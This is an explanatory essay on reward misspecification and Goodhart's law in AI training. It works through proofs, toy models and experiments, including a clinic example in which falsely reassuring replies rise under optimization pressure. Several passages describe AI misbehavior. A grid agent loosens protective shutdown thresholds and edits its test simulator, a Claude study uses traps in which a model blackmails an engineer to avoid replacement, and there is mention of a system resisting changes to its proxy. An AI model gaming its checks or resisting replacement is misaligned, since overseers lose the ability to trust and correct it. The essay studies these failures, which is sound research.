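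Training a language model can shift its probabilities by tiny amounts in very many directions, so the negative result is usually the relevant one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this result is conservative. A single bad pair of policies makes a score hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other or the loss would be trivial. Laidlaw and colleagues call this standard "clearly too restrictive". The theorem leaves almost no hope of a simplified score that is safe under unlimited optimization, but it doesn't estimate how much optimization a particular score can withstand.

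A system with a correct objective can still go wrong if it plans with an inaccurate model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on large sets of policies, such a model almost always ranks some worse policy above a better one. Under a looser definition of this failure, the paper also derives a limit on how far ahead a system can plan and still avoid it.

### Why the tail of the error matters

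A simple model does give numbers. Let G be the target value of an option and M its proxy score, with

M = G + error

Suppose G is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error doesn't depend on G. If we find an option with a very high M, how high should we expect its G to be?

If the error is also normal with variance 1, G and the error have identical distributions, so on average each makes up half of the score, and the expected G is M/2. An option with M = 10 has an expected G of 5, and one with M = 20 has 10.

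If the error has a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom instead of a normal one, its density still has a single central hump, but large errors are much more common because the density falls only with the fourth power of their size. For large M, the expected G is approximately −f′(M)/f(M), where f is the density of the error and f′ its slope. For this distribution, that is about 4/M.

| Proxy score M | Expected G, normal error | Expected G, Student-t error |
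|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

The two columns are close at low scores, so someone who tested only there would have little reason to worry. At higher scores, selecting for a higher M lowers the expected G when the error is Student-t. The larger variance of that error, 3 instead of 1, isn't the main cause, because a normal error with variance 3 would give an expected G of M/4, which still rises without limit.

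A score of 10 is very rare with either error, so options that reach it usually do so in the most probable way. With normal errors, a G of 5 and an error of 5 are far more probable than an ordinary G and an error of 10, so high scorers usually have both a high G and a large error in their favor. With the Student-t error, a G of 0 and an error of 10 are about 20,000 times more probable than a G of 5 and an error of 5, so nearly every option with that score is an ordinary one with a very large error.

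El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results of this kind for several distributions. They measure pressure by the share of options that survive selection on M. When G has an upper limit and the error follows a power law (large errors become rarer only as some power of their size), increasing the pressure makes the expected G rise, peak and then fall back to the average it would have with no selection. When both follow power laws, M becomes an excellent guide among the top scorers if G has the thicker tail, but the correlation between M and G among them turns negative if the error does.

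They also give a rule of thumb based on ρ, the correlation between M and G across all options. With a bounded goal and power-law errors, selecting a smaller share than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their rough formula allows selection down to about two options in 100 billion at a correlation of 0.99. A correlation measured at the baseline is therefore almost useless for deciding how hard to optimize unless the developer also knows something about the tail of the error distribution.

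### When the worst outcomes have the largest errors

If the error is independent of G, selecting options that score above some threshold can waste effort, but on average it can't do worse than picking at random. This holds for any error distribution, because an option with a higher G is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. A breakdown, in which people end up worse off than at the baseline, requires errors that depend on G.

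El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but its tail is thicker where G is lower. As selection on M gets stronger, the expected G falls without limit, because the options with the highest M are mostly terrible ones with rare, enormous errors.

Bounded ratings can produce this pattern. A patient can give at most five stars, but the harm behind a five-star rating has no such limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue more generally that a well-behaved measure can have a long-tailed error simply because the goal has a long tail of bad outcomes.

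They also simulated a recommendation system whose users come to want more of whatever it has shown them. The measure underestimated this habit-forming effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Of 100,000 versions, the one with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. This toy model shows how an error that looks modest on average can determine which version scores highest, though they don't offer it as strong evidence about real systems.

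*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependent errors more systematically and sorts the results by what happens to G as M rises.

| Form of Goodhart's law | What happens as selection on M increases |
|---|---|
| None | M stays informative and G approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but G still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected G stays below some level short of its maximum |
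| Strong | G falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for any case where the correlation among top scorers turns negative, so the two papers can label the same case differently.

When G and the error are both normal, dependence doesn't change the benign result. Writing a for the variance of G, b for that of the error and c for their covariance, the expected G grows in proportion to M by the factor

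(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this factor is one half, as in the earlier example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that G varies more than the error, which keeps the factor positive. But a + c is the covariance between M and G, so if a normally distributed proxy starts out positively correlated with its target, optimizing the proxy harder will raise the target on average, however strong the optimization already is.

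In their second case, thinner tails are worse. G is never negative and averages 1, and errors tend to be large where G is small. The expected G then falls roughly as (η/M)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b now measures how thin the tail is. At M = 10η, this gives about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. In this construction, a thin-tailed error becomes very large only when G is almost zero, so a high M indicates a worse option than it would with a thicker tail. A developer therefore has to consider which outcomes the score gets wrong, as well as how wrong it can be.

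### How much information would make an objective safe?

The models so far treat the score as given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify in an objective before an extremely capable agent could safely maximize it. They assume that the agent knows its environment, and that the objective is fixed and depends only on outcomes.

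Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The primordial value is the best expected result of maximizing a reward function chosen without the same information. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximized some arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. They expect the primordial value to be close to zero and the contemporary value to be much higher. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

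To reach that threshold, the proxy must satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V†‖q)

- I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r\*.
- V† is the safety threshold.
- q is the reference value for the bound, equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.
- p is the attainability, the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, taken for the most attainable outcome.
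- D(V†‖q) = V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q)). This is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q.

Loosely, D reflects how much information it takes to pick out one safe outcome. That outcome may prove impossible, so the designer needs a list of roughly 1/p alternatives.

With a threshold of 0.5, a reference value of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives 2.33 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, about the size of a small photo file. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a designer who used only comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them, which would be expensive but possible.

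Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive because they have far more extreme values in mind. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends only on the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than the information needed to describe it fully. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, fewer than seven bits would be enough to identify a safe one.

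For D alone to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the reference value would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. Reducing it from 0.01 to one in a million only raises the total from 2.3 million to 9 million bits. Attainability has a much stronger effect. If it is one in a trillion and the reference value is 0.01, the bound is 291 gigabytes. Any complete future of a power grid is surely less attainable than that, so the alarming conclusion depends on whether the designer has to treat complete futures separately.

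The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes. Nobody could then learn anything about the value of one future from the value of another, even if the two differed in a single log entry. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and extend the theorem by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell share one reward, and rewards are independent between cells. Attainability becomes the chance that an agent can reach the cell. They argue that this chance can be just as small as before, but they show it only for a special case in which the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable.

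In practice, a category such as "a year without a major blackout" includes a vast number of futures, and an agent that can't reach one of them can often reach another. If an agent could reach the most attainable cell half the time, the bound would fall below 5 bits. The theorem would then no longer show the task to be hard, though 5 bits might still not be enough to make the agent safe. Real preferences fall between these cases, since similar outcomes usually have similar values, but a small detail can occasionally change an outcome's value completely.

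Another doubtful assumption of the theorem is that what people value is unrelated to what an agent can attain. People have spent centuries making their surroundings suit them, and an agent that starts with a working power grid can easily reach many futures in which the grid still works. But it can also reach bad futures that score well. In the grid example, the agent reduces the number of recorded outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator that tests its code. The designer could patch both loopholes after noticing them, but could not be sure of having found the rest.

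### Goldilocks' Law

The same paper has a more encouraging result for systems under limited pressure, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They start from P₀, an even spread over the best policies that someone could choose without information. The agent then adopts the distribution P over policies that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy score under P) − KL(P‖P₀)

The second term is the KL divergence of P from its starting point, and λ sets the optimization pressure. At λ = 0, P does not change, and as λ grows, the proxy score gets more weight.

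They prove that for any K > 0, there is a proxy with at most K bits of information about the true reward, and some λ > 0, for which the agent beats the contemporary value. The only condition is that, with positive probability, some starting policies turn out better than others. Optimizing a crude proxy to a limited degree can therefore beat the contemporary value even when fully optimizing it would be disastrous.

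The formula's solution multiplies the starting probability of each policy by e^(λ × its proxy score). As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies. If that covariance is positive, a small enough increase in λ raises the expected true reward. A similar argument justifies Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement of a positive correlation under the baseline.

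The theorem doesn't give the right λ for a given proxy, and a positive covariance doesn't show how far the benefit extends. That depends on policies that are rare at the start but have very high proxy scores, because their probabilities grow fastest. Developers can limit optimization pressure by penalizing distance from the baseline or stopping training early, but they still have to estimate where to set the limit.

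### Degrees of catastrophe

How cautious that estimate should be depends on the size of the possible loss. A robot that breaks a vase leaves its owner worse off than no robot at all, but nobody would call this a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which followed their paper on consequentialist objectives, propose a scale with new reference values. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

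V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

V∅ is the baseline value, what people get if nobody deploys the agent. V⊥ is the orthogonal value, what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. At η = 0, people are no better off than they would be without the agent, and at η = 1, the agent has undone everything that makes the present state of the world better than an arbitrary one.

In a small grid world they use as an illustration, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 6 has lost about 23% of that difference, and one that achieves 3.9 has lost half. They also give an example from Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city. If the game instead filled every cell of the map at random, the map would almost certainly contain no city. That would still be far better than what a malicious agent could do, such as building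 the city the player most detests.

The names have changed along with the definitions. The baseline value replaces the contemporary value and refers to having no agent instead of an uninformed one. The orthogonal value replaces the primordial value. Marklund and colleagues dropped their earlier approach of imagining a very capable agent with an unrelated goal because its meaning depended on what such an agent would do, which isn't obvious. The orthogonal value instead uses the simplest distribution over courses of events that is independent of people's preferences, meaning the one with the shortest computer program that describes it.

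This choice is somewhat artificial, since it depends in principle on the programming language, and nobody can calculate V⊥ outside a toy world. But the scale distinguishes a policy slightly below the baseline from one that destroys nearly everything, while under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, both are simply below the baseline.

### Small errors that ruin and errors that help

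A small error in the score can do a lot of harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds only with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the agent moves to an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1 and leads to a goal with a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state.

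With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy keeps moving and earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the designer, wanting to encourage progress, gives the intermediate state a proxy reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. An agent that keeps moving then averages a proxy reward of about 1.03 per step, but one that stops at the intermediate state earns 5 at every step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment.

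Even a slight mixing of means and ends provably has this effect when M is large enough and ε is small enough. This happens because, in this environment, the system can't return often to the rewarding end but can stay at or return to an intermediate step with little value of its own.

Reward models can learn from human comparisons to conflate means with ends. A patient may choose the less pleasant of two treatments for the sake of later health, and a model that assumes choices reflect only immediate reward will learn that the treatment is good in itself. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting patients to resist their compulsions briefly but never builds up to the longer periods that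 would cure them. They acknowledge that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, approach reward errors from the other direction and find that some do no harm and others speed up learning. They study policy gradient, the main family of reinforcement learning methods for language models. In a simplified version, the training pressure towards an answer equals

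(its current probability) × (its score − the current average score)

A wrong score for an answer usually doesn't matter if the score is below average, because training won't favor the answer. It also matters little if the answer is very improbable, but this protection weakens as training continues. One proof requires answers with wrong scores to be exponentially rarer the longer training continues, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

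Errors in the reward can help when a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is then about −0.82, and training pushes towards the mediocre answer 89 times as strongly as towards the best one. It can concentrate on the mediocre answer and stall there for a very long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 avoids this stall. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

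They tested a practical version of this idea with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose answers had to satisfy two constraints. One score gave half credit for each constraint, and the other gave credit only for both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with half credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing score. When the two were about equally easy, both scores tended to work. Exceptions included cases where half credit succeeded and all-or-nothing failed. The theory covers only a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact knowledge of the average score.

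The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, rewarding partial progress can trap a system in a state that is easier to reach than the goal, but the effect of more training differs. In Shang and colleagues' example, the best answer still has the highest score, so the system is stuck but its target is still right. In the three-state example, the proxy scores the intermediate state highest, so better optimization only makes the agent more certain to stay there. A developer who sees progress stall needs to know which of these has happened before training harder.

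This makes a reward model's average accuracy a poor guide to how much optimization it can bear. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, and compared how much the language models improved with how often each reward model ranked pairs of answers correctly. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when they ignored errors that their theory classed as harmless, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

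### The clinic's estimate

Suppose the untrained assistant in the invented clinic gives three kinds of reply when it explains a treatment. About half are clumsy, about half are clear, and one in a thousand is falsely reassuring. The table gives each kind an invented satisfaction score and an invented value to the patient.

| Reply | Starting share | Satisfaction score | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
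| Clumsy | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Clear | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Falsely reassuring | 0.1% | 3 | −10 |

At the start, score and value have a correlation of about 0.74, which looks fairly strong. The developer can apply the formula behind Goldilocks' Law by multiplying each share by e^(λ × score) and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Pressure λ | Average score | Falsely reassuring replies | Average value |
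|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.3% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.1% | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 3.2% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 8.8% | −0.07 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 97.8% | −9.75 |

The concept breaks down just before λ = 1.5, although the satisfaction score keeps rising. At λ = 1, patients are better off on average than with the untrained assistant, but falsely reassuring replies are about ten times as common. If the clinic considers that increase unacceptable regardless of the average benefit, its limit is below λ = 1.

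The estimate depends heavily on how often the assistant gives falsely reassuring replies at the start. If only one reply in 100,000 were falsely reassuring, λ could rise to nearly 4 before patients did worse than at the baseline. But the developer can't easily distinguish that rate from one in a thousand, because even at the higher rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no falsely reassuring replies. A developer who finds none in such a sample should still plan for the higher rate and keep λ below 1 until someone has deliberately searched for replies that please patients but harm them.

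## Choosing the concept and recording where it applies

So far the clinic's developer has taken the satisfaction score as given and asked how hard to pursue it. Another concept, or the same concept in another form, might track patients' interests further from the baseline. The developer has to decide what form the concept should take and what to include in it. Writing down where the concept applies is also worthwhile, because whoever changes the assistant next year will otherwise have to guess.

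### The form of the concept

A single metric, such as the average speed of traffic, is easy to compute and check. Anyone can see what it counts, and therefore much of what it leaves out. It suits a narrow task whose result someone can observe directly. In other tasks, its omissions cause trouble. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the computer scientist Anca Dragan imagines sending a robot to clean a room where somebody has built a beautiful house of cards. A measure of tidiness would reward the robot for clearing the cards away.

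A reward model suits tasks where people recognize a good result but can't describe it, though it also learns to reward whatever else went together with their approval. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents this as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where r is the reward model's score, q is how acceptable the answer really is, s is a feature that people's choices happened to reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the score is aligned. Suppose s is length, α is 0.4, and q and s are each either 0 or 1. A short correct answer scores 0.4 and a long wrong one scores 0.6. If most of the long answers in the original data were also correct, the reward model would look accurate in tests. But on a question where the system can produce only those two answers, training would favor the wrong one.

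A rubric scores several criteria separately. For a reply about a new medicine, these might be the right dose, the serious side effects and plain language. Doctors can argue about each criterion, and a developer can see which one a bad reply failed. The total can still hide a serious failure, because in a weighted sum, like the one Gaebler and colleagues used, good marks for clarity and tone can make up for a missing warning. If the warning is a pass-or-fail item, a reply without it scores zero overall. Rubrics also tend to fill up with whatever is easiest to grade. A system optimized against a rubric may satisfy the wording of an item without its purpose, for example by burying the one serious side effect in a list of forty. Finding the items it has exploited takes evidence from outside the rubric.

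Written principles with reasons suit open-ended work, where nobody can list the situations in advance. Suppose a clinic's principles forbid the assistant to give a prognosis. That rule alone doesn't settle what to do when a patient asks whether to book a holiday for next summer. If the document adds that patients should hear such news from a doctor who can answer their questions, the assistant has a basis for deciding how to respond. But written principles are vague, so two careful readers can apply the same one differently, and so can the people or models that judge answers during training.

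Many systems combine these forms, as Gaebler and colleagues did when they turned principles into a rubric. Each step can lose part of the original concept, so a developer who wants to know what a system is optimizing for should examine the final score.

### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, narrow scope

A concept of any form can misrepresent the target value in several ways. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of error and illustrates them with traffic control.

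- **Wrong weights.** The score includes the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. A city may want short journeys and gentle acceleration, which reduces emissions, but give acceleration too little weight.
- **Wrong kind of quantity.** The score uses something else to stand for what people care about, such as average speed in place of journey time. Clicks in place of users' wellbeing is the same error in a recommendation system.
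- **Too narrow a scope.** The score measures the right thing in only some of the places or times that matter. A city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The second kind is easy to overlook because the two quantities often seem interchangeable. Suppose ten drivers each have a ten-mile journey. If they all travel at 50 miles an hour, each journey takes 12 minutes. If nine travel at 60 and the tenth at 1, the average speed rises to about 54, but the average journey now takes 69 minutes. The tenth driver's ten-hour trip has little effect on the average speed because a car's speed can't fall below zero, while its delay has no upper limit.

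Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments. With five of them, more capable agents got a higher proxy score but a lower true reward. These five were one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four with the wrong kind of quantity, and the only one with too narrow a scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the three kinds of flaw, but wrong weights could plausibly do less harm than the others. A system loses some of its score by sacrificing any attribute that has weight in the proxy, but it can sacrifice an omitted attribute without losing any.

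### Why omitted attributes fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens to the attributes that a score leaves out. In its model, a robot changes the world on behalf of a person, called the principal.

- s = (s₁, …, s_L) is the state of the world, described by the L attributes that the principal cares about.
- U(s) is the principal's utility. It increases whenever any attribute increases.
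- C(s) ≤ 0 is the limit on resources. C also increases with every attribute, so once resources are fully used, more of one thing means less of another.
- bᵢ is the lowest level that attribute i can reach.
- Ũ is the proxy. It increases with each of J attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest.

If the world settles into a final state as the robot maximizes the proxy Ũ, every attribute omitted from Ũ ends up at its lowest level. If one were still higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute included in Ũ, and raise Ũ, so the state wouldn't be final.

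Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The table works through this example from an invented starting point, and the lowest level of each attribute is zero.

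| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is useful at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. After the second row, pursuing it takes more from diversity and wellbeing than it adds elsewhere. The final gain of about 0.1 in the proxy score lowers utility by nearly 2 points. In their version of the example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss of utility whichever pair of attributes the designers rewarded.

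Leaving something out doesn't always do harm. If two attributes were worth the same and cost the same to produce at every level, the robot could exchange one for the other forever without making the principal worse off. The main theorem gives the exact conditions for guaranteed harm. Call optimization "u-costly" if it is certain to bring utility down to u or lower in the long run. The following two statements are then equivalent:

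1. For every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
2. For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

Compact here amounts to bounded, meaning that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. The condition bₖ < B means that an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the floor at zero keeps utility from falling below 14.1. In practice, a law or a physical limit can set such a floor.

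The first statement holds when there are diminishing returns of a certain kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is roughly the utility gained for each unit of resources spent on that attribute. It is enough that each attribute contributes separately to U and to C, that its sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, and that ∂C/∂sᵢ never drops below some fixed positive number. The first part is the least realistic, since the value of one thing often depends on another. A clear explanation is worth much less to a patient if it is wrong.

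### When the principal can change the proxy

The theorem assumes that the proxy never changes. In an extended version of the model, the principal checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it, or switch the robot off. Checking alone guarantees nothing, because between checks the robot could raise the proxy slightly while destroying a vast amount of something else. Against the worst possible robot, the principal's safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

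Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which wastes no resources and reduces an omitted attribute only to raise the proxy. The principal should build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state, and treat the others as fixed at their present levels. As long as the state stays close enough to its starting point, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in utility, because resources move from where they are worth less to where they are worth more. The principal can then repeat the process, provided the robot doesn't change the state too much between checks.

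In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' choice of proxy is right. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. A principal who checks often enough can stop there with a utility of 20.

A robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged would also be safe, since any gain in a suitable proxy would then be a gain in utility. If the principal can also update the proxy, and always builds it from the most and least sensitive attributes, the process reaches the best possible state, provided that U is concave and C is convex. These conditions are mathematical versions of diminishing returns and rising costs. In practice, it is hard to make a robot leave alone a large set of things that nobody has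 fully listed.

Updating the proxy is easier for the principal than writing a complete objective, because the principal only has to rank what matters most at the moment. But the ranking has to include attributes the proxy leaves out. A publisher can see its revenue within the week, but damage to a community may take a year to show, and by then the proxy will have been wrong for many updates. The principal must also remain able to change the proxy, which a capable system might try to prevent.

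### Checking a measure before use

Psychologists and health researchers have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as depression or quality of life. Before relying on a measure, they test its validity, which is whether it measures what its users think it does. One such measure is the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire that has nine questions about how often in the past two weeks a patient has had problems such as low mood, poor sleep or tiredness. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and doctors often treat a total of 10 or more out of 27 as a sign of possible depression.

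One test is whether the measure covers what matters. The nine questions match the nine symptoms that American psychiatrists use to diagnose major depression. A questionnaire about sadness alone would miss patients whose main symptom is that they no longer enjoy anything.

A valid measure should also predict other signs of the same thing. When Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams introduced the questionnaire in 2001, they compared patients' scores with interviews by mental health professionals. The threshold of 10 correctly classified 88% of the patients with major depression and 88% of those without it. Patients with higher scores also took more sick days and had more trouble with everyday activities.

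The measure should also not track things it isn't meant to measure. This is harder for the PHQ-9, because it counts tiredness, poor sleep and changes in appetite, which cancer or heart failure can also cause. Researchers can check whether scores rise with the severity of illness in patients who are physically ill but not depressed. If they do, part of the score reflects the physical illness, and the usual threshold may not suit those patients.

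Whether a measure is valid also depends on what it is used for. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are depressed. At the accuracy reported in 2001, the questionnaire would flag 88 of them and 108 of the other 900. That is acceptable for deciding whom a doctor should talk to, but a manager who counted all 196 flagged patients as depressed would report nearly twice the true number.

These tests take place when nobody is trying to change the score. An assistant trained to lower patients' PHQ-9 totals might learn to persuade patients that their tiredness doesn't count. A developer should therefore reject a concept that fails the tests, but still has to estimate how strongly an AI can optimize for a concept that passes before it breaks down.

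### Contracts and unwritten terms

Some gaps will remain after any amount of checking, and employers have the same problem when they write contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) points out that an ideal contract would specify a worker's reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. The people who draft them can't think of everything, and some terms they do think of aren't worth the cost of writing down. Other terms would be useless because no court could verify whether anyone had kept them, much as some goals are beyond current training methods. Drafters also leave terms open on purpose when they expect to know more later.

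Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it moves across a room. It trains in an empty room, and then somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't take vases into account, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk around it. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract, since the employer might charge the worker for the breakage or fire them, other employers might hear about it, and the worker would probably feel ashamed.

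A rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients, most people would sacrifice the vase, though they might not if the patients hold it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution needs a system that can predict how the people around it would judge an action in context, and that counts their expected disapproval against the action. They don't propose building in the norms of one community.

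Language models have made it much easier since 2019 to predict what people would disapprove of, but a system still has to act on the prediction. Expected disapproval is itself a proxy score, and minimizing it could favor harms that people wouldn't recognize as harms. A system also has no reputation or livelihood to lose, as a worker does, so it is deterred only by the outcomes its training has taught it to avoid.

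A result from contract economics applies more directly. When an employer can measure only one of a worker's two tasks, a weaker reward for that task can produce better results overall, because a strong reward draws effort away from the other task. This gives the clinic's developer a reason to train only lightly on satisfaction, even if more training would raise it further.

### Written principles in current practice

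AI companies increasingly give reasons for the principles they set for their models. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude models focused on explicit principles and guardrails. The current one explains what values the company wants Claude to have and why, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on Claude's behavior. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and these guidelines must not conflict with the constitution.

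On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes what they mean.

- Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Harm minimization covers firm safety limits and the foreseeable effects of a model's actions.
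- Honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is unsure.
- Human agency means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.
- Care involves attention to the circumstances of everyone affected, respect for social and professional norms, and reliable work.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and added a default about following relevant social norms, which resembles the unwritten terms of a contract. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

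Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Checking for this problem is a useful test of any set of principles. If all five values support the same reply, an example doesn't show how to weigh them. A case in which a frightened patient asks the assistant to leave out the statistics would show more, because honesty, agency and care may support different replies.

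In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons make a difference in training. They used fictional traps in which a model can achieve its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it can blackmail him.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it avoided similar traps, but this reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with temporary instructions that encouraged the model to reason about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. In these examples, the model still avoided the traps but also tended to explain why. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and using roughly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

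Training on cases like the test improved the test results but not the results of separate automated audits. It also made the test less informative, because a model could now do well on the test's traps and still misbehave elsewhere. Very different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of these examples reduced misbehavior in the traps as much as 85 million tokens of trap examples had, and the resulting model scored best overall on misbehavior in the audits. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehavior rate in the traps was 19%.

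The same work contains two examples of concepts used outside the range where they are valid. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behavior had consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough for chatting but not for tasks in which a model acts by itself. They also tried selecting training examples with the reward model that Anthropic used in ordinary training, and this worked even worse than selecting examples in which the model simply avoided the trap. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

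These experiments mostly used older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where training encourages it. Seven months later, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

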